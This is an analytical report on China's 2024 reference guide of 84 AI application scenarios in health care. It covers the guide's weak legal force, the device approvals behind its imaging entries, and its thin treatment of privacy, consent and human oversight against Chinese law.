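# China's 2024 Reference Guide to AI Application Scenarios in Health

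## What the guide is and what force it has

The Reference Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Application Scenarios in the Health Industry (*卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, the Guide) is a Chinese government list of 84 uses of artificial intelligence in health care and related industries. The National Health Commission (NHC), the ministry that supervises China's hospitals and clinics, issued it in November 2024 together with the national administrations for traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) and for disease control. The uses include software that reads CT scans, drug discovery, robots that carry meals around a hospital, and car parking. The Chinese text gives each use a number, a short definition and a paragraph on how it works and what it should achieve. The entries fall into 13 groups under four chapters.

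The Guide is official encouragement with little legal force. Its entries do not require hospitals to adopt anything. A hospital that wants to follow an entry still needs approved software, a lawful basis for using patient data, and money, none of which the Guide provides.

### Issuing bodies and date

The list is a 44-page annex, with pages numbered 3 to 46. Chinese ministries usually send out such an annex under a short covering notice that gives the issuers' names, the date and the document number. The annex itself has none of these, so the issuers and the date come from other accounts. A trade report, *China Releases Comprehensive AI Application Guidelines for Healthcare Industry*, names the three bodies. *AI+医疗,前景可期更需厘清边界*, an article by Yang and Lu on the prospects and limits of medical AI, gives the month as November 2024 and adds that the NHC acted through its General Office, which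 handles its official paperwork.

*How Far Has AI Entered Chinese Hospitals?* (Kim, 2026), a book by a lawyer, dates the guide to 6 November 2024. The day is less certain than the month, because the book's date for a later policy conflicts with a news report. It dates the Implementation Opinions on promoting and regulating "AI + healthcare" (the 2025 Opinions) to April 2025, but Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025) reported that five authorities made them public that November.

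The Guide is weak because of its content rather than the General Office's role. The 2025 Opinions also came from general offices, according to the Xinjiang Health Commission's regional plan for medical AI, *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*, yet they set targets.

### "Scenario" as a term of Chinese AI policy

The Chinese word for "scenario" is 场景 (*changjing*), which could often be translated as "use case". In policy documents it also has a commercial sense, meaning a real task in a real workplace where a company can test and improve its product.

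Six ministries, including the NHC, set out this idea in July 2022 in the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation* (2022). They described "scenario innovation" as a process that starts with the creative use of new technology and is guided by the links between supply and demand, with repeated use improving the technology and the industry growing. Companies were to lead the process, with guidance from the government. The ministries listed the "limited openness of scenario opportunities" as one obstacle, which roughly means that organisations with interesting problems were not letting AI developers work on them.

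As one remedy, the ministries encouraged local governments, large companies and industry associations to collect scenarios, select among them and publish the resulting lists regularly. They wanted support for AI firms to shift from "providing policies" and "providing projects" to "providing opportunities". On this view, a scenario list shows developers where the customers are and what they want done.

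In 2022 the ministries also gave a first, brief list of AI uses in health care, and most of it reappears in the Guide in more detail. AI-assisted imaging diagnosis is entry 1, clinical decision support is covered in entries 3 and 4, management of medical devices is entry 34, and medical robots are covered in entries 62 to 68. Public health services have their own group. Only the "virtual hospital" has no obvious successor in the Guide.

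The Guide also belongs to the national "AI+" initiative (人工智能+), which Premier Li Qiang announced in the government's work report of March 2024. The plus sign stands for joining AI to an existing industry, and the headings of all 13 groups in the Guide begin with "AI+". Local governments have also used scenario lists for the initiative, often in a more hands-on way. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展2024本市医疗大模型应用示范场景征集的通知* (2024) cited the national "AI+" decision and invited projects that use large AI models in medicine, from which officials would pick examples for others to copy. In April 2025, the Guangdong AI and Robotics Leading Group Office's *关于发布“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）的通知* (2025) listed 30 types of scenario in manufacturing, education, health care and security. The office also asked the departments in charge of each industry to open up scenarios faster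 and promised to bring suppliers and users together.

The 84 entries in the national Guide describe kinds of demand. They include no call for projects, no named hospital with a problem to solve, and no office for a company to contact, so others have to turn the descriptions into contracts.

### The form of an entry

Every entry has the same two parts. The "basic concept" (基本概念) defines the use, generally in one sentence. The "application scenario" (应用场景) is longer and tends to describe techniques first, then tasks, then hoped-for benefits.

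Entry 50, on childhood vaccination, is among the shortest in the guide. Its basic concept is using AI to find children who have missed vaccinations and get them vaccinated. The application scenario adds the steps: identify children who have missed doses under the national immunisation programme, remind their families through automated calls and text messages, and check whether the children then received the vaccine. The expected benefit is higher and more timely coverage.

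Entry 1, on medical imaging, shows the pattern more fully. The National Health Commission names two techniques, computer vision and neural networks, for use on 13 kinds of image or recording, including X-rays, CT, ultrasound, pathology slides, skin photographs and electrocardiograms. The software is meant to detect, locate and measure small lesions, display them in three dimensions and turn the images into structured data. The five examples for early screening are fractures, lung cancer, liver cancer, skin cancer and brain aneurysms. The commission then lists many benefits, including better and earlier diagnosis, data for research, less pressure on doctors and lower staffing costs.

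The entries vary widely in technical detail. Entry 15 specifies large language models for drafting medical records, while entry 50 mentions only "AI technology". Entry 29, on the quality of care, includes using barcodes and radio tags to get the right drug to the right patient, which does not require AI.

No entry sets a deadline, a budget, a numeric performance threshold or a penalty. The few numbers in the text are descriptive. Entry 42 mentions a 24-hour psychological self-help service, and entry 60 refers to seven kinds of indicator for assessing nurseries. The guide constantly uses words such as "precise" and "efficient" but never gives a measure for them. A mediocre product can therefore fit the description in entry 1 as well as a very good one does. A threshold for that entry would have to specify, for example, what share of lesions above a certain size the software must find and how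 many false alarms per scan are tolerable.

### Why the Guide does not bind hospitals

The Guide's entries do not require or forbid anything, as binding rules do, or attach the consequences that such rules usually carry. Any instruction the three issuing bodies gave to hospitals or provinces would have to be in the covering notice, because the annex contains none.

The range of the entries also suggests that the guide is advisory. The NHC supervises hospitals and clinics, but entry 21 concerns the design and pricing of commercial health insurance, entry 44 the mental health of school pupils, and entry 69 the search for new drug molecules. Insurers, schools and drug companies answer mainly to other authorities, so a list from the NHC could hardly be more than a suggestion to them.

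When the NHC wants to bind hospitals, it has stronger instruments, mainly the decree, the form in which a Chinese ministry publishes its regulations. Issue 12 of the NHC's 2025 gazette, its official bulletin, opens with two decrees and prints the 2025 Opinions further on (National Health Commission, 2025). The Guide is absent from the two gazettes closest to its release. Issue 11 of 2024 contains documents on foreign-owned hospitals, the mutual recognition of test results, and medicines in primary care at community, township and village clinics (National Health Commission, 2024). Issue 12 covers dementia and child-friendly hospitals, among other topics (National Health Commission, 2024). A gazette need not carry every notice, so the Guide's absence is only weak evidence of its rank, but it is consistent with the word "reference" in the title.

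The Chinese text of the Guide's 84 entries has no risk classes and does not forbid AI from fully replacing the judgement of medical staff. Kim makes the Guide sound like regulation, writing that it mandates control of scenarios by sorting them into high, medium and low risk, and that it repeatedly forbids such replacement.

Li reported in *环观健康2024丨AI引领医疗行业变革 智能化、精准化医疗时代即将到来* that Cao Yanlin, who heads a health-law research office at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, considers the Guide both positive and cautious about medical AI, and connects this with its use of "reference scenarios". That description is fair, because listing uses let the NHC show approval of AI in general without vouching for any product or committing to pay for one.

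The Guide has no legal force, but lower levels of government may adopt it as their own programme. One stated purpose of the Xinjiang Health Commission's plan for 2026 to 2028 is to put the Guide's scenarios into practice. Any resulting duty for a hospital in Xinjiang comes from the regional plan and the officials who supervise it.

### An example: software for lung nodules

Hospitals in China already use software to find lung nodules, small spots on a chest CT that are mostly harmless but can be early cancer. Yang (2026), in the Xinhua report *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（上）*, describes an elderly patient in Ju County, Shandong province, who had a CT scan at a township clinic for chest pain and a slight cough. The doctor there saw nothing clearly wrong, but the county hospital's nodule software, analysing the scan remotely, marked a three-millimetre spot, and the patient later had surgery. Hong Guobin,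 head of diagnostic imaging at Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou, says in the same report that his hospital's rate of missed nodules fell by about 18% with AI, and that doctors still make the final diagnosis. The 18% is the hospital's own figure, given in a news report, and is much weaker evidence than a trial.

The relevant part of the Guide for this hospital is entry 1, which mentions CT scans, small lesions and early screening for lung cancer, but not nodules by name. Its title includes the word 辅助, "assistance", the Guide's usual term for AI that supports a professional who keeps the decision. The head of radiology can cite the entry in a budget request, and a software company can cite it in a sales pitch. The Guide gives the hospital only this support and a description of the use.

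The software needs approval from a different body, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), which approves medical devices, including software that counts as one. Broadly, the NMPA evaluates the product before it goes on sale, and the NHC supervises the hospitals that use it. An NMPA approval covers one company's product for a stated purpose, while entry 1 covers a whole family of uses. Approval for lung nodules would not cover fractures, for example, although both uses fit the entry. None of the 84 entries mentions device approval.

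Drug and device regulators have a separate scenario list, the Shanghai Medical Products Administration's *药品监管人工智能典型应用场景清单*. It covers AI for the regulator's own work, so it would not help a hospital choose nodule software. One listed use is a language model that checks whether an application to register a drug or device meets the formal requirements and drafts the letter asking for missing documents.

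The software also has to process patients' scans, and China's Personal Information Protection Law treats medical information as sensitive and sets stricter conditions for handling it. If the company wants to keep the scans to train its next version, that separate purpose needs its own justification. Entry 1 includes the hope that imaging data will become material for research, but a reference guide does not give the hospital or the company a right to use anyone's scans.

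The last requirement is money. In November 2024, at almost the same time as the guide, the national health insurer issued pricing guidance for radiology. Yicai Global's *We are still some distance away from the medical scene* (2024) reports that the insurer placed AI-assisted diagnosis under the main examination at the same price, to support the use of AI in clinics without adding to patients' costs. A hospital that runs nodule software on a chest CT therefore charges the same as it would without the software, and has to cover the licence from existing income, a government grant or savings. Entry 1 mentions possible savings from faster reading and lower staffing costs but does not estimate their size.

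## What the 84 scenarios encourage

The Guide's four chapters differ greatly in size. The first, on medical services and their management, has more entries than the last two combined.

| Chapter | Groups, with number of entries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Medical service management | Medical services 15, pharmacy 3, insurance 3, TCM 6, hospital management 11 | 38 |
| Primary-level public health | Health management 8, public health 8, elderly care and childcare 7 | 23 |
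| Industry development | Medical robots 7, drug development 3, TCM industry 3 | 13 |
| Teaching and research | Medical teaching 5, medical research 5 | 10 |

Health administration has no chapter of its own. Most of it comes under hospital management, which includes staff rosters (entry 30), operating theatres (31), equipment repairs (34) and hospital finances (38). The few tools for government officials, such as entry 48 on responding to health emergencies, are in other groups.

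Cui Weinan of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told Li that the scenarios cover a patient's whole path from admission to discharge. The medical services group roughly follows that path. A chatbot suggests the right department (entry 8) and takes a medical history before the consultation (10), other software supports diagnosis and treatment (1 to 7), and an automated caller checks on the patient afterwards (12). Much of the rest of the Guide covers activities outside that path, such as growing medicinal herbs.

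The Guide also lists fewer than 84 distinct uses of AI, because some entries overlap. Entries 70 and 80 both involve searching hospital records for people who qualify for a clinical trial, and entries 35 and 66 both use robots to deliver supplies. Entry 65, the "medical consultation robot", is a chatbot for hospital websites and apps with much the same function as the one in entry 9.

### From reading scans to designing drugs

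The imaging software in entry 1 marks and measures lesions, and can draft the report for the doctor who reads the images. In entry 2, software assesses image quality for the technician and checks reports for omissions and contradictions. The software in entry 7 outlines tumours and nearby organs so that doctors can plan radiotherapy.

Entry 4 covers software for primary-care doctors, trained on treatment guidelines for common and chronic illnesses. During a consultation, it uses the patient's complaint, history, examination and test results to suggest a diagnosis, alternatives to consider, further tests, drugs and, if necessary, a referral. It also checks prescriptions and helps the doctor write the record.

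One reason for such software is that patients have been using village clinics less. *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* (Wang, 2025) cites national survey data showing that the probability of visiting a village clinic fell by 44% between 2011 and 2018. Over the same period, outpatient visits to county hospitals rose by 56% and self-medication by 20%. Wang attributes the shift to poor access, limited capacity and a lack of trust. Better advice on diagnosis could help with capacity and perhaps with trust, but it would not reduce the distance to a clinic.

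Evidence that decision support improves primary care is limited. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiovascular Health in China* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in urban primary care in which software helped doctors treat high blood pressure. Treatment followed the guidelines more closely, and patients' blood pressure fell by 1.5 mm Hg, compared with a rise of 0.3 mm Hg under usual care. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.006) but small, and Liu and colleagues caution that its effect on long-term health and its relevance to rural areas are still unclear. The trial also covered a single condition with established guidelines, which is an easier test than a patient with an unknown illness, as in entry 4.

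Entry 15 describes a large language model that drafts medical records for doctors. The model is trained on a collection of good records and uses a patient's past visits, current complaint and test results to write outpatient notes, admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. It also checks existing records for gaps and errors.

Entries 10 and 28 cover the steps before and after this drafting. The chatbot in entry 10 interviews the patient and prepares a history that the doctor can reuse, and the software in entry 28 checks the quality of finished documents for hospital managers. A hospital that adopted all three tools would use AI to collect, write and check the same record. If the chatbot misunderstood a patient, the mistake could pass into the draft, and the final check might miss it because the record would still be complete and consistent.

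Entry 16 covers reviewing prescriptions before the patient pays. Developers turn drug labels and clinical guidelines into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about drugs and diseases. The software checks each new prescription against this network and a set of review rules, and warns of unsuitable drugs, harmful interactions or incorrectly written prescriptions. It also tracks antibiotic use. The main user is the pharmacist, who can step in before the patient receives the drug. The prescribing doctor also sees prompts on screen.

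Entry 47 covers software that detects outbreaks using many patients' records, including diagnoses, inpatient notes, laboratory results, imaging reports and medication use. The software issues an early warning when it finds unusual patterns across time and place, such as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia or several linked deaths. The entry does not specify users, but the obvious ones are disease-control officials and hospital infection teams.

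The National Health Commission limits the hospital data for entry 47 to "secondary" hospitals and above, which leaves out most township and village clinics. An outbreak of mild illness could therefore spread for some time before it appeared in the data. The stated aim is greater sensitivity, or missing fewer real outbreaks. More sensitive systems usually raise more false alarms, and the entry sets no limit on these.

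Entry 69 covers drug design software for chemists and biologists. The software uses data on molecules, chemical reactions and drug targets, the parts of the body on which a drug acts. It screens large numbers of compounds for ones likely to act on a target, predicts how the body will absorb them and whether they will be toxic, and works backwards from a promising molecule to find a way to make it. Laboratory experiments and clinical trials still have to confirm the predictions.

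Wang lists a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, among the results of AI drug discovery. In a trial of the drug with 71 patients at 21 sites, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres in the treated group Wang cites and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The trial was too small to establish how well the drug works, and a good result for one drug does not show that AI makes drug development more successful in general.

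### Entries that stretch the idea of a scenario

Entry 29, on the quality of care, covers barcodes, radio tags (RFID), treatment pathways, satisfaction surveys and statistics on results. A hospital could implement all of these with ordinary databases and scanners. Neither the entry's basic concept nor its application scenario contains the term "artificial intelligence" or the name of any AI technique. Only the word "intelligent" in its title and the "AI+" heading of its group connect it to AI.

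Entry 36, on hospital parking, mentions AI but has little to do with medicine. The system uses satellite and Bluetooth positioning, along with data on parking demand. Patients can reserve a space and get directions back to their car, and the hospital can fill its car park more efficiently. The entry aims to make visits easier, as does entry 11, which covers appointment reminders and directions inside the building.

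Entry 23 covers meridian testing. In TCM, meridians are channels through which vital energy, or *qi*, flows. A device takes readings from the patient, and software trained on TCM case records turns them into results on five dimensions: meridians, internal organs, constitution, *qi* and blood, and emotions. Clinicians can use the results as a reference.

It is hard to see how anyone would check the National Health Commission's claim that the results will be accurate. If software marks a lung nodule, a surgeon can remove it and a pathologist can examine the tissue. Anatomists have found no structure that corresponds to a meridian, so a developer could at most show that the device agrees with TCM practitioners or gives the same result twice. Neither test would show that the device measures something real in the body.

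The title of entry 20 does not match its text. The title (医保智能核算) refers to accounting for medical insurance, and the term 医保 normally means the public scheme. The text describes underwriting, in which an insurer estimates a person's health risk before deciding whether to offer cover and on what terms. The software, used mainly by the insurer, analyses ultrasound reports, X-rays and electrocardiograms, and learns from many medical records how different factors affect the risk of disease.

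The mismatch may be a drafting error, since the words for accounting (核算) and underwriting (核保) differ by one character, but it affects what the entry encourages. Accounting software would help settle bills for care already received, while underwriting software could make cover more expensive or harder to get for people in poor health. China's basic public insurance does not set terms based on an individual's health, so the text fits commercial insurers much better.

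As these cases show, the Guide uses "scenario" loosely, for almost any task in the health sector that digital technology might improve, including tasks that need no AI and tasks whose results are hard to verify.

### Staff time, primary care, TCM and childcare

Saving staff time is the most common aim across the groups. At least seven entries list a lighter workload as a benefit, whether for doctors (entries 1 and 51), people who make follow-up calls (12), clinical staff in general (14 and 65), pharmacists (18) or car-park attendants (36). Lower labour costs appear in entries 1, 32, 35 and 66.

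The two aims can conflict. A hospital might use the time it saves to give patients longer consultations, or it might employ fewer people. Entry 10 lists more time for doctors to talk with patients among its benefits, while the chatbot in Entry 9 is meant to replace traditional hospital guides and human customer service.

Primary care is more prominent in the headings than in the entries. The second chapter has "primary-level" (基层) in its title, yet much of its content, such as radiation-dose estimates (entry 53), is for specialists. Only entry 4 is specifically for primary-care doctors. Cao Yanlin, the health-law researcher, told Li that this kind of software could raise the standard of primary care and make it easier for people to see a doctor. Some other entries would help indirectly. Entry 39, for instance, pools a district's health records so that its clinics and hospitals can jointly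 manage patients with diabetes, tuberculosis and other diseases.

The Guide gives traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) eleven entries across three of its four chapters, which is unsurprising because the national TCM administration was one of the three issuing bodies. Several are TCM versions of other entries. For example, entry 24 covers reviewing herbal prescriptions, as entry 16 does for prescriptions in general, and entry 25 covers the quality of TCM case records. In entry 22, devices examine the patient's face, tongue and pulse, and software suggests a treatment. Entries 26 and 27 cover passing on the methods of famous practitioners and studying the results of TCM treatment. Other entries cover wellness advice (40), a robot for acupuncture and massage (64), and growing, identifying and processing herbs (72 to 74).

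Some of these uses are much easier to evaluate than meridian testing. The system in entry 73 uses an electronic eye, nose and tongue to tell genuine herbs from false ones, and a laboratory can check its results against samples of known origin. The software in entry 24 relies on published lists of maximum doses and of herbs that patients should not take together, so a researcher can measure how many breaches it finds without taking a position on TCM theory.

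Six entries (56 to 61) cover childcare, all on nurseries for very young children. Three of the applications are a question service for parents and staff (56), training plans (57) and a simulated baby on which trainees practise feeding, burping and changing nappies (58). The other three produce reports for regulators on supply and demand (59), assess the quality of nurseries (60), and use live video to detect strangers, crowding and smoke (61).

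These entries reflect the NHC's responsibilities as well as medical need, because the commission also oversees nurseries and population policy. Entry 59 links nursery regulation to the analysis of population growth.

Elderly care shares a group with childcare but has only one entry (55), on sensors and wearable devices that monitor health and detect falls. According to Wang, China had 254 million people aged 60 and over in 2019 and will have about 402 million by 2040. Older people would also benefit from the entries on chronic disease (41 and 46) and rehabilitation robots (63), so the imbalance is smaller than it seems from the number of entries on elderly care.

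### What was already in use in 2024

The Guide does not separate established uses from ideas that still needed years of research. Imaging was the most established use. Li reported in December 2024 that it was the earliest and most widely used form of medical AI in China, and that more than 90 imaging products had received a Class III certificate by the middle of that year. Class III is the highest of China's three risk classes for medical devices, and only the NMPA can approve products in it. Cao attributed imaging's lead to its fairly standardised, good-quality data.

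*Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* (Zhang and Yan, 2026) gives the most detailed count, with 154 AI devices approved up to 30 June 2025, 106 of them for radiology. Annual approvals rose from 9 in 2020 to 45 in 2024, with 20 more in the first half of 2025. Software for lung nodules was the most common type, with 14 approvals, followed by software that assesses narrowed coronary arteries, with 8. Clinical trials supported 116 of the 123 Class III devices.

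The other 31 devices were in Class II, which provincial regulators can approve. Wang's statement that China puts all medical AI software in Class III is therefore out of date. Zhang and Yan trace the change to 2021 rules that moved some lower-risk software with mature algorithms into Class II.

By October 2025, the date of the latest official total, the NMPA had approved more than 110 Class III software products based on deep learning, according to the *Economic Information Daily*'s *多款产品获市场准入 AI医疗器械商业化提速* (2026). The products work with nine types of data, including CT, X-ray and retinal images. The total is lower than Zhang and Yan's because it leaves out Class II products and software built into other equipment. It also predates the 2026 approvals, which include software for cervical cell slides and for stomach endoscopy, and China's first Class III AI product in nuclear medicine.

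Even within entry 1, some uses had far more approved products than others. Of the 154 devices Zhang and Yan counted, 96 used CT data and only three used ultrasound. Hospitals could choose among several approved products for lung nodules in 2024, but the count included none that used skin photographs and none for skin cancer, which is one of the entry's five examples for early screening.

Approval also does not show how much doctors use a product or how well it works in practice. United Imaging, a Shanghai manufacturer, says its lung-nodule software is in more than 2,000 hospitals and has increased the detection rate by 32%. Zhang and Yan repeat the company's figures. In 2026, Liu and colleagues described clinical use of most AI screening tools for heart disease as still limited.

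Chatbots for patients were also already in use, but with less regulatory evidence behind them. Liu and colleagues report that Zhejiang province launched an AI health assistant for its residents in 2024. Zhang and Yan found no approved device for direct use by patients, so such services apparently operated outside the device approval system. They also found none in a TCM specialty, though several of the guide's TCM entries, such as herb farming, would not need device approval. Their search relied on AI terms in the product descriptions and may have missed some devices.

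Other entries were closer to research proposals. Entry 45, on inherited diseases, would require scientists to discover new biological markers and work out how they relate to the disease before building the prediction software. Entry 76 requires simulations of human biology at every level from molecules to the whole body. Outbreak detection was somewhere in between. Cao told Li that the use of AI could still grow in that area and in the management of chronic disease.

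Hospitals' use of language models has changed most since the Guide came out. Li counted more than 30 generative AI models for medicine in China in 2024, but hospitals were not necessarily using them for their records. By October 2026, more hospitals were developing their own large language models and building AI into their daily work, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026). Drafting medical records (entry 15) is therefore a much more realistic goal for an ordinary hospital than it was in November 2024.

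## What the guide says about safety and ethics

The Guide has no general section on safety, ethics, liability, consent or evaluation. The annex consists only of its 84 entries. A hospital that wants to know what could go wrong with an application, or how to check that the software works, has to look in other documents.

The guide does not contain the Chinese words for "ethics" (伦理) or "informed consent" (知情同意). "Privacy" (隐私) appears only in entry 80. The word for responsibility or liability (责任) appears once, in entry 21, where it refers to what an insurance policy covers.

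The guide often uses the word "safety" (安全), but almost always for a benefit that AI will bring, such as safer prescribing (entry 16) or safer surgery (entry 62). The errors it mentions are mostly human ones that software will reduce (entries 29 and 35). One exception is the delivery robot in entry 66, which should avoid collisions. No entry mentions that imaging software can miss a tumour or that a language model can make up a symptom, and none calls for hospitals to test a product on their own patients before relying on it.

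The Guide's purpose partly explains this. In *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, the Chinese legal scholars Wang and Zhou (2025) describe that purpose as promoting new uses of AI in health. The caution Cao Yanlin described to Li lies in the Guide's status as a reference, not in any warnings.

### Safeguards in individual entries

Five entries contain some kind of safeguard. The most detailed is in entry 80, on recruiting patients for clinical trials. Software reads admission details, doctors' notes, test results and scans, compares them with a trial's criteria and recommends candidates to the doctor. The National Health Commission calls for stronger privacy protection here through removing identifying details, limiting access and supervising the process. It also wants staff to know more about information security and the law.

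With these methods, fewer people would see a patient's name, but a doctor would still have to learn the candidate's identity to invite them. The entry does not specify whether patients should agree before the software searches their records. Entry 70 describes nearly the same search for drug trials but includes no privacy measures, although it includes reporting serious adverse events during the trial.

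Entries 77 to 79 have a similar problem. Entry 77 uses real cases to build virtual patients for medical students, and its first step is to de-identify them. Entry 78 also uses real cases for teaching, and entry 79 uses them in articles and videos for the public, but neither includes de-identification. A public video could expose a patient far more than a classroom exercise would.

Entry 41, on chronic disease, calls for collecting patients' data "in accordance with laws and rules" (依法依规) but does not specify which ones. Entry 39, on pooling a district's health records, lacks even this phrase.

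Entry 5 describes software that gives specialists "explainable" (可解释) treatment plans when they discuss a case together. The NHC does not define the term, so a developer could offer anything from a highlighted area on a scan to a list of the guidelines behind a recommendation. The explanation is for the specialists, not the patient. Entry 3, which covers decision support for cancer, stroke, depression and other diseases, has no such requirement. The remaining safeguard is a crisis hotline in the counselling service of entry 42.

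The guide's safeguards do not match the level of risk. Their placement seems to reflect the habits of different drafters more than a decision about which uses need them.

### What "assistance" covers

The Guide's main safeguard is implicit in the word "assistance" (辅助), which usually means that a professional makes the decision. The word appears in 20 of the 84 titles (entries 1 to 7, 15 to 18, 22, 27, 28, 57, 59, 70, 71, 75 and 82).

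However, the word in a title does not reliably show who is in charge. Entry 18 is called assistance, but its software advises patients directly on when to take their medicines, what to avoid and how to deal with side effects. One of its benefits is less work for pharmacists, and the entry does not require a pharmacist to check the advice. The title of entry 62, on surgical robots, lacks the word, but the text repeatedly describes the robot as helping a surgeon. Four of the 20 titles concern staff training, market oversight, teaching and research, where there may be no patient.

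Even where a doctor clearly makes the final decision, the NHC does not describe how the doctor should check the software's output. A radiologist could read the scan before seeing the software's marks, read it afterwards, or look only at the marks, and these are very different checks. If a department used the software to cut staff, the remaining doctors would have less time to find the software's mistakes.

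Wang and Zhou explain that the NMPA's 2021 classification principles for medical devices separate software that assists decisions from software that only processes or measures data. Software that judges the nature of a lesion or suggests a treatment belongs in Class III if the safety and effectiveness of its algorithm are not yet well established, while software that only supplies measurements for reference belongs in Class II. The NMPA wants stronger evidence before software advises doctors, because they may follow bad advice.

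### Four entries without a clear human check

Entry 64 describes a robot that gives acupuncture and massage. It finds the acupuncture points, performs "autonomous assessment and diagnosis" (自主评估与诊断), recommends a treatment and adjusts it according to blood flow, temperature and shape at each point. The text mentions neither a practitioner nor a patient. Acupuncture is usually safe, but a needle that goes too deep into the chest can puncture a lung. The entry does not cover who sets the depth, who watches the treatment or who can stop the machine, all of which a clinic would need to know.

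The chatbot in entry 9, which answers questions about hospital procedures in place of human staff, carries much less risk. Nobody checks its answers before patients read them, which is acceptable for a question about where to pay but less so if a patient in the queue types that they have chest pain. The entry has no procedure for passing that patient to a nurse, and a hospital that had removed its human guides might have no one nearby to notice. The NHC also suggests giving the chatbot a lifelike virtual human form, but doesn't ask hospitals to tell patients that they are talking to software.

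Entry 42 covers psychological counselling by AI at any hour. The software assesses whether a user needs company, professional counselling, advice or a psychological test, then offers exercises, a peer community or a conversation with a digital copy of an expert. No counsellor reviews these assessments. The software can recommend the crisis hotline, but the entry ties this to detecting that a user wants human or expert help. People at risk of suicide may not ask for help, and the entry does not mention suicide or a clinician who would be alerted.

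The robot for psychiatric patients in entry 43 does issue warnings when an assessment produces a critical score, and it lets doctors talk to patients remotely. Patients on a hospital ward also have staff nearby. Yang and Lu describe an inpatient at Peking University Sixth Hospital who has long suffered from anxiety and says the hospital's counselling robot calms her by guiding her through imagining a walk on a beach. Her experience is weak evidence of how safe a similar service would be for someone alone at home at night.

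Entry 44 raises the hardest ethical questions because it is about school pupils. The system collects records of their daily behaviour, physiological readings, psychological test results, abilities, values and exam scores. It screens pupils for psychological crises, grades the risk, supports diagnosis and produces a profile of each pupil. Education officials, schools and parents receive development plans, counselling advice and crisis intervention plans.

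Entry 44 includes "assisted diagnosis" in its basic concept but does not name a clinician who makes the diagnosis. It mentions counsellors only as people whose research the system will support. A false alarm could label a healthy child as a risk, and a missed crisis could falsely reassure the parents. The entry gives pupils no way to refuse, see or correct their profile. It also does not limit how long a school keeps the profile or prevent its use in decisions about discipline or admission.

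### Does other law fill the gap?

One defence of the Guide is that the NHC could leave out consent and privacy because a list of uses need not repeat duties that hospitals already have. Shu Ting, a main drafter of the country's 2022 rules on online care, made the general argument to the health reporter Yao. She said that every law and standard for hospitals applies equally to online hospitals, and that new technology is no reason to break them.

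The opposite view is that readers will treat unconditional official encouragement as permission. Hospital managers and software companies may know the 84 entries much better than the laws that apply to these uses. The few safeguards in the text could even mislead, since a reader who sees privacy mentioned in entry 80 might conclude that it matters less in the other 83.

The law on personal data supports the defence. According to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, the Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent for the use of health information, a stricter test of necessity and an assessment of how the use affects people. Wang and Zhou add that organisations must tell people why they need the information and how its use affects them. They also describe a rule that when health data is reused for a new purpose, at least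 five people should fit the same description after de-identification, so that no one stands out.

These duties are much stricter than anything in the Guide. A hospital could follow all three privacy methods in entry 80 and still break the law by failing to obtain consent. In entry 44, a school would have to explain why detecting a crisis requires knowing a pupil's values and exam scores, which may be difficult.

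The NHC has set explicit limits on AI before, in the 2022 rules on online diagnosis and treatment (互联网诊疗监管细则), which it issued with the national TCM administration. Article 13 bars AI software from impersonating a doctor or taking the doctor's place in providing care. Article 21 requires the treating doctor to write prescriptions personally and strictly forbids AI from generating them automatically.

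These National Health Commission rules also require patients to give informed consent before online care begins, but they do not require consent to AI specifically. Hospitals must keep recordings and chat logs for at least three years and medical records for at least 15, so an investigator could reconstruct an online consultation. Hospitals must also have a system for reporting adverse events.

The rules may also restrict some uses that the Guide encourages. Under entry 14, discharged patients can consult online with an expert or the expert's "digital double" (数字分身). If a consultation with the double amounts to diagnosis or treatment, Article 13 appears to forbid the double from replacing the doctor. The drug recommendations in entry 4 are easier to reconcile with the ban on automatic prescriptions, provided that the doctor actually considers each one before prescribing.

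The main weakness of the 2022 rules is their scope. They cover online care as the National Health Commission defined it in 2018, which is follow-up visits for some common and chronic diseases, and family-doctor services, provided over the internet by a medical institution's own doctors. An acupuncture robot in a clinic and a school's profiling system fall outside this definition. So does a chatbot that only gives directions, because it does not diagnose or treat patients. The counselling service in entry 42 might fall within the rules if a hospital used it for online follow-up, but probably not if a technology company offered it as a self-help app.

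Device approval fills only part of this gap. A robot that inserts needles would almost certainly need approval. But according to Wang and Zhou, software is not a medical device if it works only with information such as patients' own descriptions of their symptoms, so many chatbots would not be covered.

Existing rules also need enforcement. In February 2025, three months after the Guide, Hunan province's medical insurance bureau banned online hospitals from using AI to generate prescriptions for retail pharmacies. Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025) linked the ban to health-care providers' rush to adopt generative AI. Modern Express (2025) pointed out that the 2022 rules already contained the same ban. A heart doctor in Beijing told the newspaper that many hospitals used AI to help doctors, but that people should still decide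 on prescriptions and treatment. Because Hunan repeated an existing ban, it seems that its officials did not trust everyone to know or obey it.

Wang and Zhou report that by June 2025 more than 830 hospitals had installed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on their own systems, and they call for detailed rules on how hospitals use them. The Guide was probably not the main cause of this rapid adoption, because DeepSeek released its cheap and openly available R1 model only in January 2025. Still, hospitals were making these decisions with an official list of uses for AI but no matching official list of precautions.

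In March 2025, an expert consensus set out some precautions for using DeepSeek in medical institutions. The Shenzhen Health Commission says a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences convened the experts. Under the consensus, as Wang and Zhou summarise it, hospitals should first assess clinical need, the quality of data and equipment, and legal and ethical risks. This professional advice is not binding. Later in 2025, the government's own policy gave safety more prominence. *Guidelines to Boost 'AI+' in Healthcare and Medical Services* (Lin, 2025) describes the 2025 Opinions as combining better and more efficient care with safety.

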